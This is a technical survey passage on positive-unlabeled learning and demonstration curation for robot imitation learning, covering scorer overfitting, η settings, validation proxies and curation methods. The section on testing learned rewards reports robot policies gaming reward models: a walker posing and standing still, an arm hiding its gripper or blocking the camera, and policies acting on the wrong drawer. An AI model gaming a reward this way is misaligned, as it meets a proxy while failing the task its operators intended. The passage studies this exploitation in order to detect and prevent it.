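All of these methods need a scorer that gives high scores to good behaviour outside its training data, which is hard to train with a small trusted set. In the hardest HalfCheetah test of Xu and colleagues, the trusted set had 1,000 state-action pairs, while a scorer with the layers they describe has about 69,000 adjustable parameters, enough to memorise every pair. A scorer that has memorised them gives high scores to the trusted recordings and a low score to a new recording by the same expert. The problem isn't visible in the training loss, which keeps falling as the network memorises more.

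### A small trusted set beside a large pool

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, studied weighted cloning with a pool of a million examples and much smaller trusted sets. They built on the density-ratio weights of Li and colleagues and gave two reasons why the scorer trains badly.

One is that the imbalance shifts the scores. Suppose the pool has β times as many examples as the trusted set, and the loss counts every example equally. The ideal score is then

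d = p/(p + βu).

With β = 100, a pair that is equally common in the trusted set and the pool scores about 0.01 instead of 0.5. On its own, this shift should do little harm to the method's policy. The method weights each pair by d/(1 − d), which here equals p/(βu), so every weight is 100 times too small and the best policy stays the same. The shift matters mainly because the method clips scores to between 0.01 and 0.99. At β = 100, this gives every pair that is rarer in the trusted set than in the pool the same minimum weight. Averaging the loss over each set separately removes the shift.

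The other reason applies no matter how the loss counts examples. A few trusted examples give a noisy estimate of the density ratio, and training is especially unstable early on.

To steady the scorer, Yoon and Seo add a penalty,

λ · mean of (d − p̂/(p̂ + û))²,

which pulls each score towards a rough estimate made in advance. Here p̂ and û estimate how common a pair is in the trusted set and in the pool. Each is the product of two numbers: the density of the state, from a model that describes the states as a set of bell-shaped clusters, and the probability of the action under a policy cloned from that file alone. The penalty has full weight for the first 10,000 training steps and about a tenth of that by step 20,000.

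With 10,000 trusted examples, the penalty improved Li and colleagues' method on all four simulated robots tested. The score rose from 82.5 to 88.0 on the Hopper, from 81.8 to 84.9 on the HalfCheetah, from 73.9 to 78.4 on a two-legged walker and from 66.8 to 71.4 on the Ant. The reported spread is about 1 point either way, so the gains look real but modest.

The penalty can't supply information that the trusted set lacks. The cloned policy behind p̂ trains on the same trusted examples as the scorer, so it can also memorise them and give a low probability to good actions it has not seen. The cluster model may be more useful because it is too simple to memorise individual states. Yoon and Seo acknowledge that their method also relies on the pool containing states that the expert doesn't visit, and covering them fairly evenly.

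### When the policy produces the pool

In adversarial imitation, the pool is the learner's own behaviour, and an ordinary scorer treats all of it as bad. Xu and Denil argue that this makes sense only at the start, when the policy moves almost at random and separating its attempts from the expert's also separates failure from success. Once the policy begins to succeed, some of its attempts should be scored like the expert's, and the scorer can distinguish them from the expert's only by using details irrelevant to the task. Xu and Denil therefore treat the learner's attempts as unlabelled and train the scorer with the floored PU risk.

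Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, applied the same argument to image generators, whose best pictures can look as real as photographs. In tests on five image datasets with four kinds of loss, the PU version had the better image-quality score in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

Xu and Denil used three simulated tasks: making a two-legged walker move forward, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking one block on another. A policy trained on the true reward supplied 50 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking. The scorer received only camera images, while the policy received exact positions and joint readings, so the tests mostly measured the quality of the scoring. Each method had five trials per task.

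All methods came close to the expert's performance on the walker. On lifting, the ordinary scorer worked only with heavy augmentation, while the floored PU scorer learned faster and reached near-expert performance. On stacking, the ordinary scorer began to overfit after about 10 million steps, even with augmentation. The floored PU scorer fell short of the expert on this task but finished far ahead of the ordinary scorer.

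Xu and Denil tracked both scorers' outputs on the lifting task throughout training, using the training demonstrations, held-out demonstrations by the same expert, and a set of failed attempts. Both scorers rejected the failures. The ordinary scorer kept accepting its training demonstrations but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. The PU scorer accepted every demonstration in both sets.

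Some fall in the ordinary scores is normal, since even an ideal ordinary scorer gives everything 0.5 once the policy matches the expert. But an ideal scorer would score both sets of demonstrations the same. A misleading cue shared by all the expert's demonstrations can't explain the gap either, because the held-out ones would contain it too, so the ordinary scorer must have memorised individual demonstrations.

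Some of the PU advantage over the ordinary scorer may come from extra tuning. Xu and Denil tuned η for each task and settled on 0.25 for the walker, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. The ordinary scorer has no such setting.

A much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), found a smaller role for PU learning. It trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, varying over 50 design choices, and compared the PU loss with other ways to prevent overfitting. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, were only slightly worse. On the four easiest tasks, the scorer needed none of these methods.

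However, the PU loss beat spectral normalisation on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. Orsini and colleagues also found that scorers needed more protection against overfitting with human data, and they suspect that a scorer can more easily overfit to a person's quirks than to a trained policy's. Two tasks are too few to be conclusive, but their demonstrations are closer to a real trusted set than Xu and Denil's were.

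### Testing whether a learned reward is reliable

Xu and Denil also used PU learning to correct the opposite error, rewards that are too high. They trained a reward model on states labelled with the true reward and then trained a policy to maximise the model's output. The model was accurate near its training data but sometimes predicted far too much reward elsewhere, and the policy learned to reach those states. The walker struck a walking pose and stood still. The arm moved its gripper out of the camera's view and kept collecting reward after it had dropped the object. On the stacking task, it blocked the camera so that no objects were visible.

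Their remedy was a second network, trained with the floored PU risk, that judges whether the reward model can be relied on in a given state. The states with known rewards form the labelled class, because the model's error there is known to be small, and the policy's own experience is the unlabelled mixture. Here a high score means "the reward model is probably accurate", and the state itself may be good or bad. The policy receives

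r(s) if d(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise,

where r(s) is the learned reward. In the three examples, this set the reward to zero once the walker had stopped, the gripper had left the picture or the arm had blocked the view.

On the walker, a plain reward model soon stopped improving the policy. Taking the lowest prediction of several reward models helped at first, but the policy later got worse because none of the models was reliable in the new states. Every version with a reliability test did well there. On stacking, a test that treated all the policy's experience as unreliable worked at first, then failed as it overfitted. With the floored PU test, the policy reached the best possible performance.

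The reward model was trained on a wide range of states, taken from every stage of an expert's training, from random movement to mastery. With narrower data, the test would give no reward for a successful method that looked unfamiliar. The test also cannot correct errors in familiar states.

Robot policies still exploit learned rewards. *CriticHack* (2026) used reward models that score camera images to train policies to open a drawer. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1 per cent. Both rates rose in all five runs with the reward model Robometer. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate at least as much without adding wrong-object failures. A test for unfamiliar states might miss this problem, because opening the wrong object can look much like opening the right one.

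*Dream2Reward* (2026) learns only from successful demonstrations. Its model predicts how the scene should change next and rewards the robot when the actual change is similar in direction and size. The model stays fixed while the policy trains, and the paper reports less reward exploitation than with models that estimate task progress.

### A true share that rises while η stays fixed

When the pool consists of the learner's attempts, the true share of good behaviour in it rises as the policy improves. Xu and Denil point this out but keep η fixed. The table gives the ideal scores for behaviour that appears only in successful attempts. The last column gives the reward, −log(1 − d), calculated from the PU score.

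| True share in the pool | Ordinary score | PU score, η = 0.5 | Reward from the PU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | runs to 1 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Early in training, η is too high. When the true share is 0.05, the floored loss still pushes the scorer to rate about half the pool as expert behaviour, so the most convincing failures get high scores. This may help, since a near miss is a step towards success, but it can also reward a policy for stopping at the near miss.

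Late in training, η is too low, so successful behaviour again scores lower the more often the policy produces it. When every attempt succeeds, the PU score is no better than the ordinary one. A scorer that memorises the demonstrations can again lower its loss by separating them from equally good attempts.

The share of successes in the pool changes more slowly if the pool keeps old attempts. Suppose the success rate rises steadily from 0 to 100 per cent and the pool keeps everything. At the end, half of the stored attempts are successes, so an η of 0.5 is about right even though the current policy never fails. This may be one reason fixed values of η worked as well as they did.

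Xu and Denil suggest raising η on a schedule or estimating it repeatedly during training, but they did not test either. A team that can check whether each attempt succeeded could estimate η by counting successes, but it would then also have labelled failures and much less need for PU learning. Some recent work updates the whole reward model rather than just η. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a model to predict success from the robot's recent history and retrains it on new attempts as the policy changes. On real robots, success rates rose by 20 to 26 per cent over the starting policies. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the reward model, since reinforcement learning with a fixed one might also have improved the policies.

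### Treating the demonstrations as unlabelled

Xu and Denil's approach still assumes that every demonstration is good. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reverse the roles. Their method, UID, has no trusted set. The demonstrations are the unlabelled mixture, and the labelled class is the policy's current behaviour. The scorer minimises

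α E_π[−log(1 − d)] + max{0, E_D[−log d] − α E_π[−log d]},

where E_π is an average over the policy's behaviour, E_D an average over the demonstrations, and α the assumed share of demonstrations that resemble what the policy does now. The policy's reward is −log(1 − d), as in ordinary adversarial imitation.

The reasoning is that an untrained policy acts badly, so demonstrations that resemble its behaviour are probably bad, and removing them leaves the good ones for the policy to imitate. If m(x) is the density of the demonstrations and b(x) is the density of the policy's behaviour, the ideal score is 1 − αb(x)/m(x) wherever this is positive.

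Suppose half the demonstrations show a sound grip and half a clumsy one, the policy uses the clumsy grip 70 per cent of the time, and α is 0.7. The reward is then 0.87 for the sound grip and 0.02 for the clumsy one. Ordinary adversarial imitation would give 0.98 and 0.54, a much weaker preference for the sound grip. But if the policy improves to using the sound grip 70 per cent of the time, the UID rewards swap, and training pushes it back towards an even split. This happens because the ideal scorer has evidence only about which demonstrations the policy does not yet resemble, and none about their quality.

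Wang, Du and Xu prove that the optimal policy under their objective matches the whole mixture. They describe this as learning from the best demonstrations first and from the rest gradually. Their method should therefore help most while the policy is still worse than the demonstrations as a group.

The UID experiments used three simulated robots and equal numbers of demonstrations from one optimal policy and three worse ones. The worse policies came either from stopping training early or from adding noise to the actions. The experiments added UID to two kinds of adversarial imitation, and it raised returns in all 12 comparisons, by 8 to 52 per cent. The improvement over the original form of adversarial imitation was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in four of six cases. UID also did best of five methods on a nut-fitting task with ten human demonstrations, only three of which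 earned a high reward.

The scorer's behaviour matched the theory. An ordinary scorer accepted both good and bad demonstrations. UID's scorer rejected many of the bad ones, but over time it also accepted fewer of the good ones. An α of 0.7 worked best in most tests, including some where the real share of bad demonstrations was different. In the same experiments, a PU scorer that treated the policy's behaviour as unlabelled did about as well as an ordinary scorer and sometimes worse, as expected when the demonstrations contain the mistakes.

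### The loop between policy and scorer in DWBC

In DWBC, the scorer takes log π(a|s) from the current policy as input, and its scores then set the weights for training that policy. An error in either network can therefore affect the other, even though the pool of demonstrations is fixed.

Xu and colleagues argue that the policy and the scorer help each other. A good policy gives high probability to expert actions and low probability to others, which makes the expert actions in the pool easier to find. A good scorer gives those actions larger weights, which improves the policy. They contrast this with adversarial training, in which each network improves at the other's expense. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues nevertheless call the design similar to a generative adversarial network. Both descriptions have some basis. Each network has its own loss, which supports the first, but the weights in the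 policy's loss are derived by assuming that the policy is trained to increase the scorer's loss, which supports the second.

The loop can also make the policy worse. If the policy has memorised the trusted set, it gives trusted actions a very high probability and other good actions a low one, so log π shows which file a pair came from. The scorer can then separate the files using log π alone, and training does little to teach it about quality. Good actions in the pool score low, get small weights and remain improbable under the policy, which keeps their scores low.

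The signal can be very strong. Suppose a Gaussian policy controls six motors, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each command. An action that matches the policy's prediction exactly has a log-density of about 12.5, while an equally good action that differs by 0.2 on every motor has a log-density of about −35.5. Xu and colleagues bring log π into the range from −20 to 10, but if they do so by clipping, the two actions would still get the highest and lowest values in that range.

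DWBC is partly protected against learning only from the trusted set, because even the lowest-scoring pool pairs keep some weight. If the scorer learns only to tell which file a pair came from, the trusted set gets about 64 per cent of the total weight and the pool gets 36 per cent, spread evenly over its good and bad pairs. The policy is then less likely to just memorise the trusted set, but it also copies the pool's mistakes. Xu and colleagues also use weight decay on the policy network, which helps prevent overfitting.

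Their published comparisons don't include DWBC without log π, so we can't tell from them whether the loop helps or hurts overall. Orsini and colleagues tested a related idea in adversarial imitation by adding log π directly to the scorer's output before converting it to a probability. This significantly reduced performance, mainly because it worked badly with one reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on old experience. The result is weak evidence about DWBC, which uses no such algorithm and takes log π as an ordinary input to the scorer.

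*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) also makes the scorer depend on the current policy, but trains it to estimate whether a recorded action is better than what the policy would do. The paper argues that weighting demonstrations by their resemblance to the expert wastes good ones from outside the expert's usual states. Each state-action pair is instead weighted by its score if the score is above 0.5, and gets zero weight otherwise. The labels for good actions still come from the expert data, so a scorer that memorises that data could fail in the same way.

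### Clipping, slow updates, warm-up and freezing

Xu and colleagues argue that clipping protects the policy when the scorer is completely wrong, as it may be early in training. This is true of the trusted weights, which are the same at scores of 0.1 and 0.9. For the pool, clipping only limits the damage, because a bad pair that wrongly scores 0.9 still has a weight of 10. If most of the pool is bad and scores that high, the trusted set gets only about 16 per cent of the total weight, compared with 73 per cent when every score is 0.5.

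The protection can be weaker in related methods. *Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* clips the score d to the same range but weights each trusted pair by 10 − 1/d, which is meant to remove bad examples from the trusted set. The weight is zero at a score of 0.1, so if the scorer wrongly gives a good trusted pair that score, the pair drops out of the policy's training until its score rises.

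Updating a scorer slowly gives it less opportunity to memorise. DWBC updates its scorer only once every 100 steps, or 5,000 times in a full run. Orsini and colleagues found that the PU loss worked best when the scorer's learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, and suspect that slow learning itself prevents overfitting. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) limits its adversarial stage to 10 passes, with a very low learning rate, to keep errors in the policy and scorer from compounding. Its method performed very well even without that stage. Slower updates don't change the training objective, so the scorer can still overfit in a long enough run.

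Updating only when necessary may work better than updating constantly. After deployment, Yoon and Seo's method retrains the scorer and policy on the robot's own experience, but only after more than 20 consecutive steps in unfamiliar states. This did better than learning from all the experience and cut training time by about 54 per cent. The scorer treats the new experience as the opposite of expert behaviour, which Xu and Denil object to, but gives it less weight in less familiar states.

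A **warm-up** trains the policy by cloning before joint training begins. In the experiments of Orsini and colleagues, the benefit usually vanished quickly because the untrained scorer and critic sent the policy in the wrong direction. Warming up the scorer as well might prevent this. In DWBC, a long warm-up on the trusted set alone could be harmful because the policy memorises those examples. Cloning the pool as well avoids that, but the policy then starts out copying the most common behaviour, good or bad.

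**Freezing the policy** while the scorer trains breaks the feedback loop between them. The frozen policy in *Dexora* had trained only on simulated data, so it could not have memorised the trusted recordings. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) goes further and leaves the policy out of the scorer's input. It trains a PU scorer on states and actions, then trains the policy. The scorer can still overfit, but the policy can't make the overfitting worse.

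Scores can vary even when the policy is frozen. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) paused policy training in an adversarial method but kept training the scorer, and rewards varied widely between runs of the unchanged policy.

Splitting the data would address the memorisation more directly. A team could split both the trusted trajectories and the pool in half, train a policy on each half, and compute log π for every recording with the policy that had not trained on it. A high log π would then mean the action was predictable from other recordings, which is closer to the help Xu and colleagues wanted from the policy. The method needs at least two trusted trajectories, and preferably many more, since each policy would see only half of them.

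## Checking whether the scores are right

Testing a scorer on trusted recordings held out of training shows how much good behaviour it misses, but not how much bad behaviour it accepts. Without labelled bad examples, a user can't measure ordinary accuracy. Researchers usually can, because their benchmarks come with true labels or rewards that the learner never sees. According to *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, many PU methods need a validation set with examples of both classes to choose their settings or decide when to stop training. A user who had such a set could train an ordinary classifier instead.

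Some experiments avoid this. Xu and colleagues used the same α and η on all 36 datasets and averaged the last ten evaluations of each run instead of reporting the best one. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* used no tuning and notes that unbiased tuning without labelled negatives requires extra assumptions. These practices make comparisons fairer, but they don't help anyone choose settings for a new pool.

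### Validating with trusted and pool data only

The counting equation of du Plessis and colleagues offers one way out. Turned round, it gives a measure called proxy accuracy:

2η × (share of held-out trusted examples accepted) + (share of held-out pool examples rejected).

If η is correct and the trusted examples are representative, the proxy accuracy equals, on average, the true accuracy plus the true share. Given enough data, the scorer with the highest proxy accuracy is then also the most accurate. The table estimates the accuracy of four rules in the A, B, C example by subtracting the true share, 0.2, from each rule's proxy accuracy. The biased trusted set is the earlier one with 20 per cent A and 80 per cent B.

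| Rule | True accuracy | Estimate, representative trusted set | Estimate, biased trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accept only A | 96% | 96% | 72% |
| Accept only B | 64% | 64% | 88% |
| Accept A and B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When the trusted set is representative, a poor guess at the share η need not change which rule is chosen, because accepting only A has the highest proxy accuracy for any η between 0.1 and 0.6. Validation selects the worst rule in the table if the trusted set is biased, because the held-out examples have the same bias as the training examples.

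Small held-out sets also make accuracy estimates imprecise. With 20 independent held-out trusted examples, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, so two settings that differ by a point or two are hard to tell apart. The split also has to keep each trajectory whole, and several of the datasets used by Xu and colleagues have only one trusted trajectory, which leaves nothing to hold out.

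A second measure, proxy AUC, can be computed without assuming what share of the pool is good. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random good example scores higher than a random bad one, with ties counting as half. Proxy AUC replaces the bad examples with random ones from the pool. This lowers the value because some pool examples are good, but on average it keeps the scorers in the same order. In the A, B, C example, the ideal scores have a true AUC of 0.975 and a proxy AUC of 0.88.

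*Classification of Fermi Blazars of Uncertain Type Using Positive-Unlabelled Machine Learning* (2026), which sorts distant galaxies by their gamma-ray emissions, uses another measure that needs no share. It tunes each PU classifier over 150 trials to maximise

(share of trusted examples accepted)² / (share of all examples accepted).

This measure is proportional to the share of good examples that are accepted times the share of accepted examples that are good. It equals 4 for accepting only A and 2.5 for accepting both A and B. With the biased trusted set, it is also higher for B.

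*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* compared these proxies with true labels for 17 PU algorithms. On one task with small photographs, choosing settings by proxy accuracy instead of true validation accuracy lowered the resulting accuracy by less than 3 percentage points for 22 of the 23 algorithm versions tested. The exception, Holistic-PU, fell from 81.8 to 50.2 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. No algorithm was best throughout, and some early, simple ones did well.

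Proxy AUC was less reliable for choosing settings that give high accuracy. Using it to tune an algorithm called P³Mix-E produced a classifier that ranked the photographs well, with a true AUC of 0.926, but accepted all of them, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. Tuning by proxy accuracy gave a lower AUC, 0.888, but an accuracy of 72.7 per cent. A user who plans to keep the top tenth of a pool can therefore tune by proxy AUC, but one who plans to keep everything that scores above 0.5 needs proxy accuracy. Neither measure tests whether the scores are calibrated, which matters for weighted cloning. The PU risk on held-out data does, but only if η is right and the trusted set is representative.

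### Labels, harm and success

A scorer can match the hidden labels and still produce a policy no better than the one from simple filtering by return, as PUBC did on one Ant dataset. A bad demonstration can be harmless, like one with a slight tremor. A filter can also remove the harmful demonstrations but discard so many useful ones that the policy's success rate doesn't rise.

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, from June 2026, measured detection and success separately by planting known defects. It started with clean, scripted demonstrations of a simulated arm picking up an object and carrying it to a goal. Of these, 40 per cent were then given either subtle defects or a structural one. The subtle defects were shaky actions, tremor, a recording cut off about halfway, and an added detour. The structural defect was opening the gripper while carrying the object, which drops it short of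 the goal.

Seven scorers rated the demonstrations without seeing the defect labels. Five used only the actions:

- smoothness of the movement
- "entropy", here the standard deviation of the actions, with more variation counting as better
- the length of the recording
- an isolation forest, which looks for outliers in a summary of the actions
- an ensemble score based on the same kind of summary.

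The other two also used the states. A nearest-neighbour scorer measured how close each trajectory was to the most similar others, and trajectory alignment measured how well each one agreed with the whole dataset.

For each scorer, the audit trained cloning policies on 150 demonstrations that the scorer ranked highly and ran each policy 50 times. The results are averages over three training runs. Detection is the AUC for telling clean demonstrations from defective ones, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means every defective demonstration scored higher than every clean one.

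| Scorer | Detection, subtle | Detection, early release | Success, subtle | Success, early release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 0.54 | 71% | 35% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 0.86 | not given | 48% |
| Length | 0.63 | 0.50 | 57% | 39% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | 0.76 | not given | 37% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 70% | 27% |
| Ensemble | 0.00 | 0.29 | 56% | 32% |
| Entropy | 0.00 | 0.47 | 41% | 31% |
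| No filtering | – | – | 55% | 36% |
| Filtering by the true labels | – | – | 72% | 63% |

The isolation forest was the best detector of subtle defects but did little better than chance on early releases. No action-only scorer clearly improved the policy when the defect was an early release. Smoothness and the ensemble tended to score early-release demonstrations above clean ones. Filtering with these scores gave lower average success than no filtering, though the differences were within the variation between runs.

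The nearest-neighbour method did best on early releases, raising success from 36 to 48 per cent. The audit describes this as a third of the possible improvement, but its printed averages put the share at about 45 per cent. Trajectory alignment also detected the defect fairly well but barely improved the policy. The audit suggests that comparing each trajectory with the whole dataset, rather than with its close neighbours, dilutes the signal.

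The success rates for subtle defects are much less certain. The ensemble and entropy scorers both ranked the demonstrations almost exactly backwards, but their policies' success rates differed by 15 points. With only three runs and standard deviations of up to 20 points, that difference means little. The audit also used one simple task, one kind of policy and artificial defects. The defects were designed so that one kind would show in the actions and the other only in the states, so the action-only scorers failed partly because of that design.

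None of the seven scorers uses a trusted set, so the audit is only indirect evidence about PU learning. A PU scorer normally takes the state and action together as input, and could learn that trusted demonstrations never open the gripper halfway to the goal. The states after the drop would also differ from those in the trusted set. This advantage disappears if the scorer ignores part of its input or has memorised the trusted set. It also disappears if someone picks the trusted set by smoothness alone, since the smoothness scorer preferred the demonstrations that dropped the object. *Dexora* guards against this by also requiring a successful replay. As with any other scorer, a PU scorer might detect defects well without improving the policy.

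### Using the scorer to choose a policy

Xu and colleagues tested whether a DWBC scorer could pick the best of several finished policies without running them. The scorer can compare policies because it takes log π(a|s) as an input. For each policy, they computed the log-probability it gave to every trusted action, passed that value to the scorer with the state and action, and averaged the scores.

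They did this for the Hopper, the pen-turning hand and a two-legged walker. For each, they trained nine policies, using three methods (cloning the trusted set, ORIL and DWBC) on three datasets. The average score put almost every pair of policies in the same order as their true returns. If this held more widely, a user could choose among policies without risking a bad one on a real robot.

However, the log-probability alone might have ranked the policies just as well. The states and actions are the same for every candidate, so only log π can change the score, and a policy that gives trusted actions a higher probability will probably score higher. Xu and colleagues don't report a comparison with log-probability alone.

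The trusted pairs were also used to train the scorer and most of the policies. A policy that has memorised them will score well however it behaves elsewhere, and the average leaves out the unfamiliar states a policy reaches after a mistake. Nine policies from three methods are a small sample, and a user choosing between settings of a single method would face smaller differences. Even a perfect ranking of policies would not show whether the scorer had labelled the pool correctly.

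### Learning from trial runs

A team that can run the robot can judge demonstrations by testing a policy that imitates them. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) introduces Demo-SCORE, a method that starts with demonstrations that all complete the task. It trains a policy on all of them, runs several saved versions of that policy and records whether each run succeeds. It then trains a small classifier to tell states in successful runs from states in failed ones. Finally, it drops each demonstration whose average predicted chance of success is below a threshold and trains a new policy on the rest.

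The robot's failed runs provide the labelled bad examples that PU learning lacks. They also change the meaning of "good" from what works for a person to what works for the robot. A person may pick up a pen reliably by the edge of its cap, but the robot kept failing when it copied this grip, so the filter removed those demonstrations.

On a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, Demo-SCORE raised the average success rate from 79.9 to 94.4 per cent. It still reached 92.0 per cent with fewer than 100 trial runs in total. On four real-robot tasks, the average gain was almost 30 percentage points, with 30 trials for each policy.

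The main risk is that the classifier learns quirks of the runs that don't apply to the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues therefore train it on runs from earlier versions of the policy and validate it on runs from the last one. Without this step, the average on the nut task fell to 88.5 per cent. The method also works poorly if the first policy never succeeds or cannot reproduce some of the demonstrated strategies. Filtering can also leave the final policy familiar with fewer states, so Chen and colleagues recommend it only for the last stage of training.

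*CUPID* also needs trial runs, but asks how each demonstration affected the policy's actions in them. It estimates the influence of a demonstration ξ as

the average over runs of (R/H) × the sum of the effects of ξ on log π(a′|s′),

where R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, H is the length of the run, and the sum covers every state s′ and action a′ in it. A demonstration therefore gets a high value if it made the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. To estimate each effect without retraining, the method calculates how the policy would change if the demonstration counted slightly more in training.

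Policies trained on CUPID's selections, less than a third of the data, matched the best diffusion policies on a standard set of simulated tasks. CUPID needs runs from only one version of the policy, and they don't have to include both successes and failures. But its calculation holds for small changes around one trained policy, so it may mislead when a team removes many demonstrations at once. The estimate will also be noisy if there are only a few runs. If the policy never gets past the first half of a task, its runs contain little evidence about how the demonstrations handle the second half.

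### Predictable actions and shared errors

DemInf, by Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, needs neither trial runs nor trusted examples. It scores demonstrations by their contribution to the mutual information between states and actions,

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A|S) measures how uncertain the action remains once the state is known. The mutual information, H(A) − H(A|S), is high when the robot does many different things but the state largely determines which one, which should make the data easier to clone. DemInf compresses each state and each action into a few numbers, estimates the mutual information from the distances between similar state-action pairs, and averages the estimate over each demonstration.

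DemInf's rankings agreed well with human quality labels on simulated and real robots. When the task was putting dishes in a rack, they exactly matched a ranking based on the labels. In a simulated task of moving a can, policies trained on the filtered data beat those trained on all the data by more than 10 per cent. However, when a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, training on all the data did slightly better than training on the half that DemInf selected, perhaps because this harder task needed more data.

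Predictable behaviour is not always good. Hejna and colleagues warn that a long pause can raise a demonstration's score because the next action is easy to predict. Grasping scores low even in good demonstrations because the moment the gripper closes is hard to predict, so DemInf doesn't filter individual steps. A mistake that most operators make in the same way would also be predictable. Sojib and colleagues' filter has a similar weakness, and they explicitly assume that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. That assumption fails for many pools in this field, where good behaviour may be a few per cent of the data.

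Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, use a few trusted demonstrations and a policy already trained on other robot data. Their method, PICKER, compares the errors that this policy makes on trusted and candidate demonstrations. An error here is the difference between the demonstrated action and the predicted one. If the policy reaches too far left in both cases, training on the candidate should help correct the error on the trusted demonstration as well. The score for a pair of examples is

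(similarity of the two states inside the policy) × (similarity in the direction of the two errors).

PICKER averages this over the 64 best-matching trusted examples, then over the whole candidate demonstration. It needs no further training or trial runs before the selection.

The main test used five trusted demonstrations for each new task and a pool of 4,500 demonstrations of other tasks. After further training on PICKER's selection, a policy succeeded 35.3 per cent of the time, compared with 30.9 per cent for a random selection and 31.8 per cent for the trusted demonstrations alone. A second test used pools in which operators of different skill did the same task, which is closer to the problem PU learning addresses. Of the demonstrations PICKER selected, 76 per cent came from the best operators, compared with 63 per cent for STRAP, which matches visual features. The success rates were almost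 the same, at 58.2 per cent for PICKER and 57.3 per cent for STRAP, so clearly better labels again made little difference to the policy.

Jeong and colleagues expect PICKER to work badly if the original policy makes large errors, because those errors are little help in judging a candidate. They derive the score from the effect of a single small training step, so it may become outdated as training continues. When they replaced the error with a more exact quantity from the same derivation, success fell by 4 points, which suggests that the derivation doesn't fully explain why the method works. PICKER also needs its trusted examples to cover the task, so it may undervalue recoveries, as a PU scorer may.

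### What a few labelled bad examples add

A random sample of bad recordings gives a direct estimate of how often a scorer accepts them, but the estimate is very uncertain if the sample is small. A scorer that rejects all 30 recordings in a sample could still accept almost 10 per cent of all bad recordings, at 95 per cent confidence. In a pool of 100 good and 900 bad recordings, it would then accept nearly as many bad recordings as there are good ones.

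Watching a random sample of the recordings the scorer accepted can be an efficient check. If 45 of 50 sampled recordings are good, the estimate is that about 90 per cent of the accepted set is good, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The sample doesn't show how many good recordings the scorer missed, but held-out trusted examples can be used to estimate this if they are representative.

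Labelled bad examples also help to determine the true share. For any threshold, the share is

(pool accepted − bad accepted) / (trusted accepted − bad accepted),

where each quantity is a fraction of its group. A threshold that accepts A and B in the A, B, C example gives (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.2, which is correct. Without the bad examples, the same threshold gave 0.4. This calculation does not require a region containing only good behaviour.

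A labelled sample of bad demonstrations can also reveal a biased trusted set, which can't be detected from the trusted set and pool alone. With the biased set from the table, accepting A and B still gives 0.2, but accepting only A gives 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. If the samples are large, a disagreement like this means that either the trusted examples or the bad ones are unrepresentative. The bad examples would be unrepresentative if, for example, someone had labelled only dramatic crashes.

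The scorer can then train on all three kinds of data. The PU risk already has an indirect estimate of the loss on bad behaviour, and the labelled examples give a direct one. A setting γ between 0 and 1 mixes them:

R(d) = η E_p[−log d] + (1 − γ)(1 − η) E_n[−log(1 − d)] + γ {E_u[−log(1 − d)] − η E_p[−log(1 − d)]}.

Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary two-class training, and setting γ = 1 gives the PU risk. If η is right and both labelled samples are representative, the two estimates agree on average for a fixed scorer, so γ changes only the noise. A smaller γ is better when there are more labelled bad examples. The user can choose γ by validation, since labelled examples of both classes are now available.

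### When only bad behaviour has labels

Bad examples are sometimes easier to collect than good ones, because accidents and complaints leave records. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, study this case with 50 labelled unsafe trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some not. Their baseline DWBC-NU swaps the classes in the PU risk, and the loss as printed in the paper has no floor. The score d estimates how likely a pair is to be unsafe, η is the assumed share of unsafe behaviour, and the policy clones the pool with weight 1 − d. With ideal scores, this reproduces the safe behaviour exactly.

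SafeMIL draws K trajectories from the unsafe set and K from the pool, and trains a network to give the unsafe group a higher total cost. Comparing single trajectories would often be misleading, because the one from the pool may also be unsafe. If a tenth of the pool is safe, a group of 64 random pool trajectories has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing at least one safe trajectory. SafeMIL then trains the policy by behaviour cloning on the pool, giving less weight to trajectories with a higher predicted cost.

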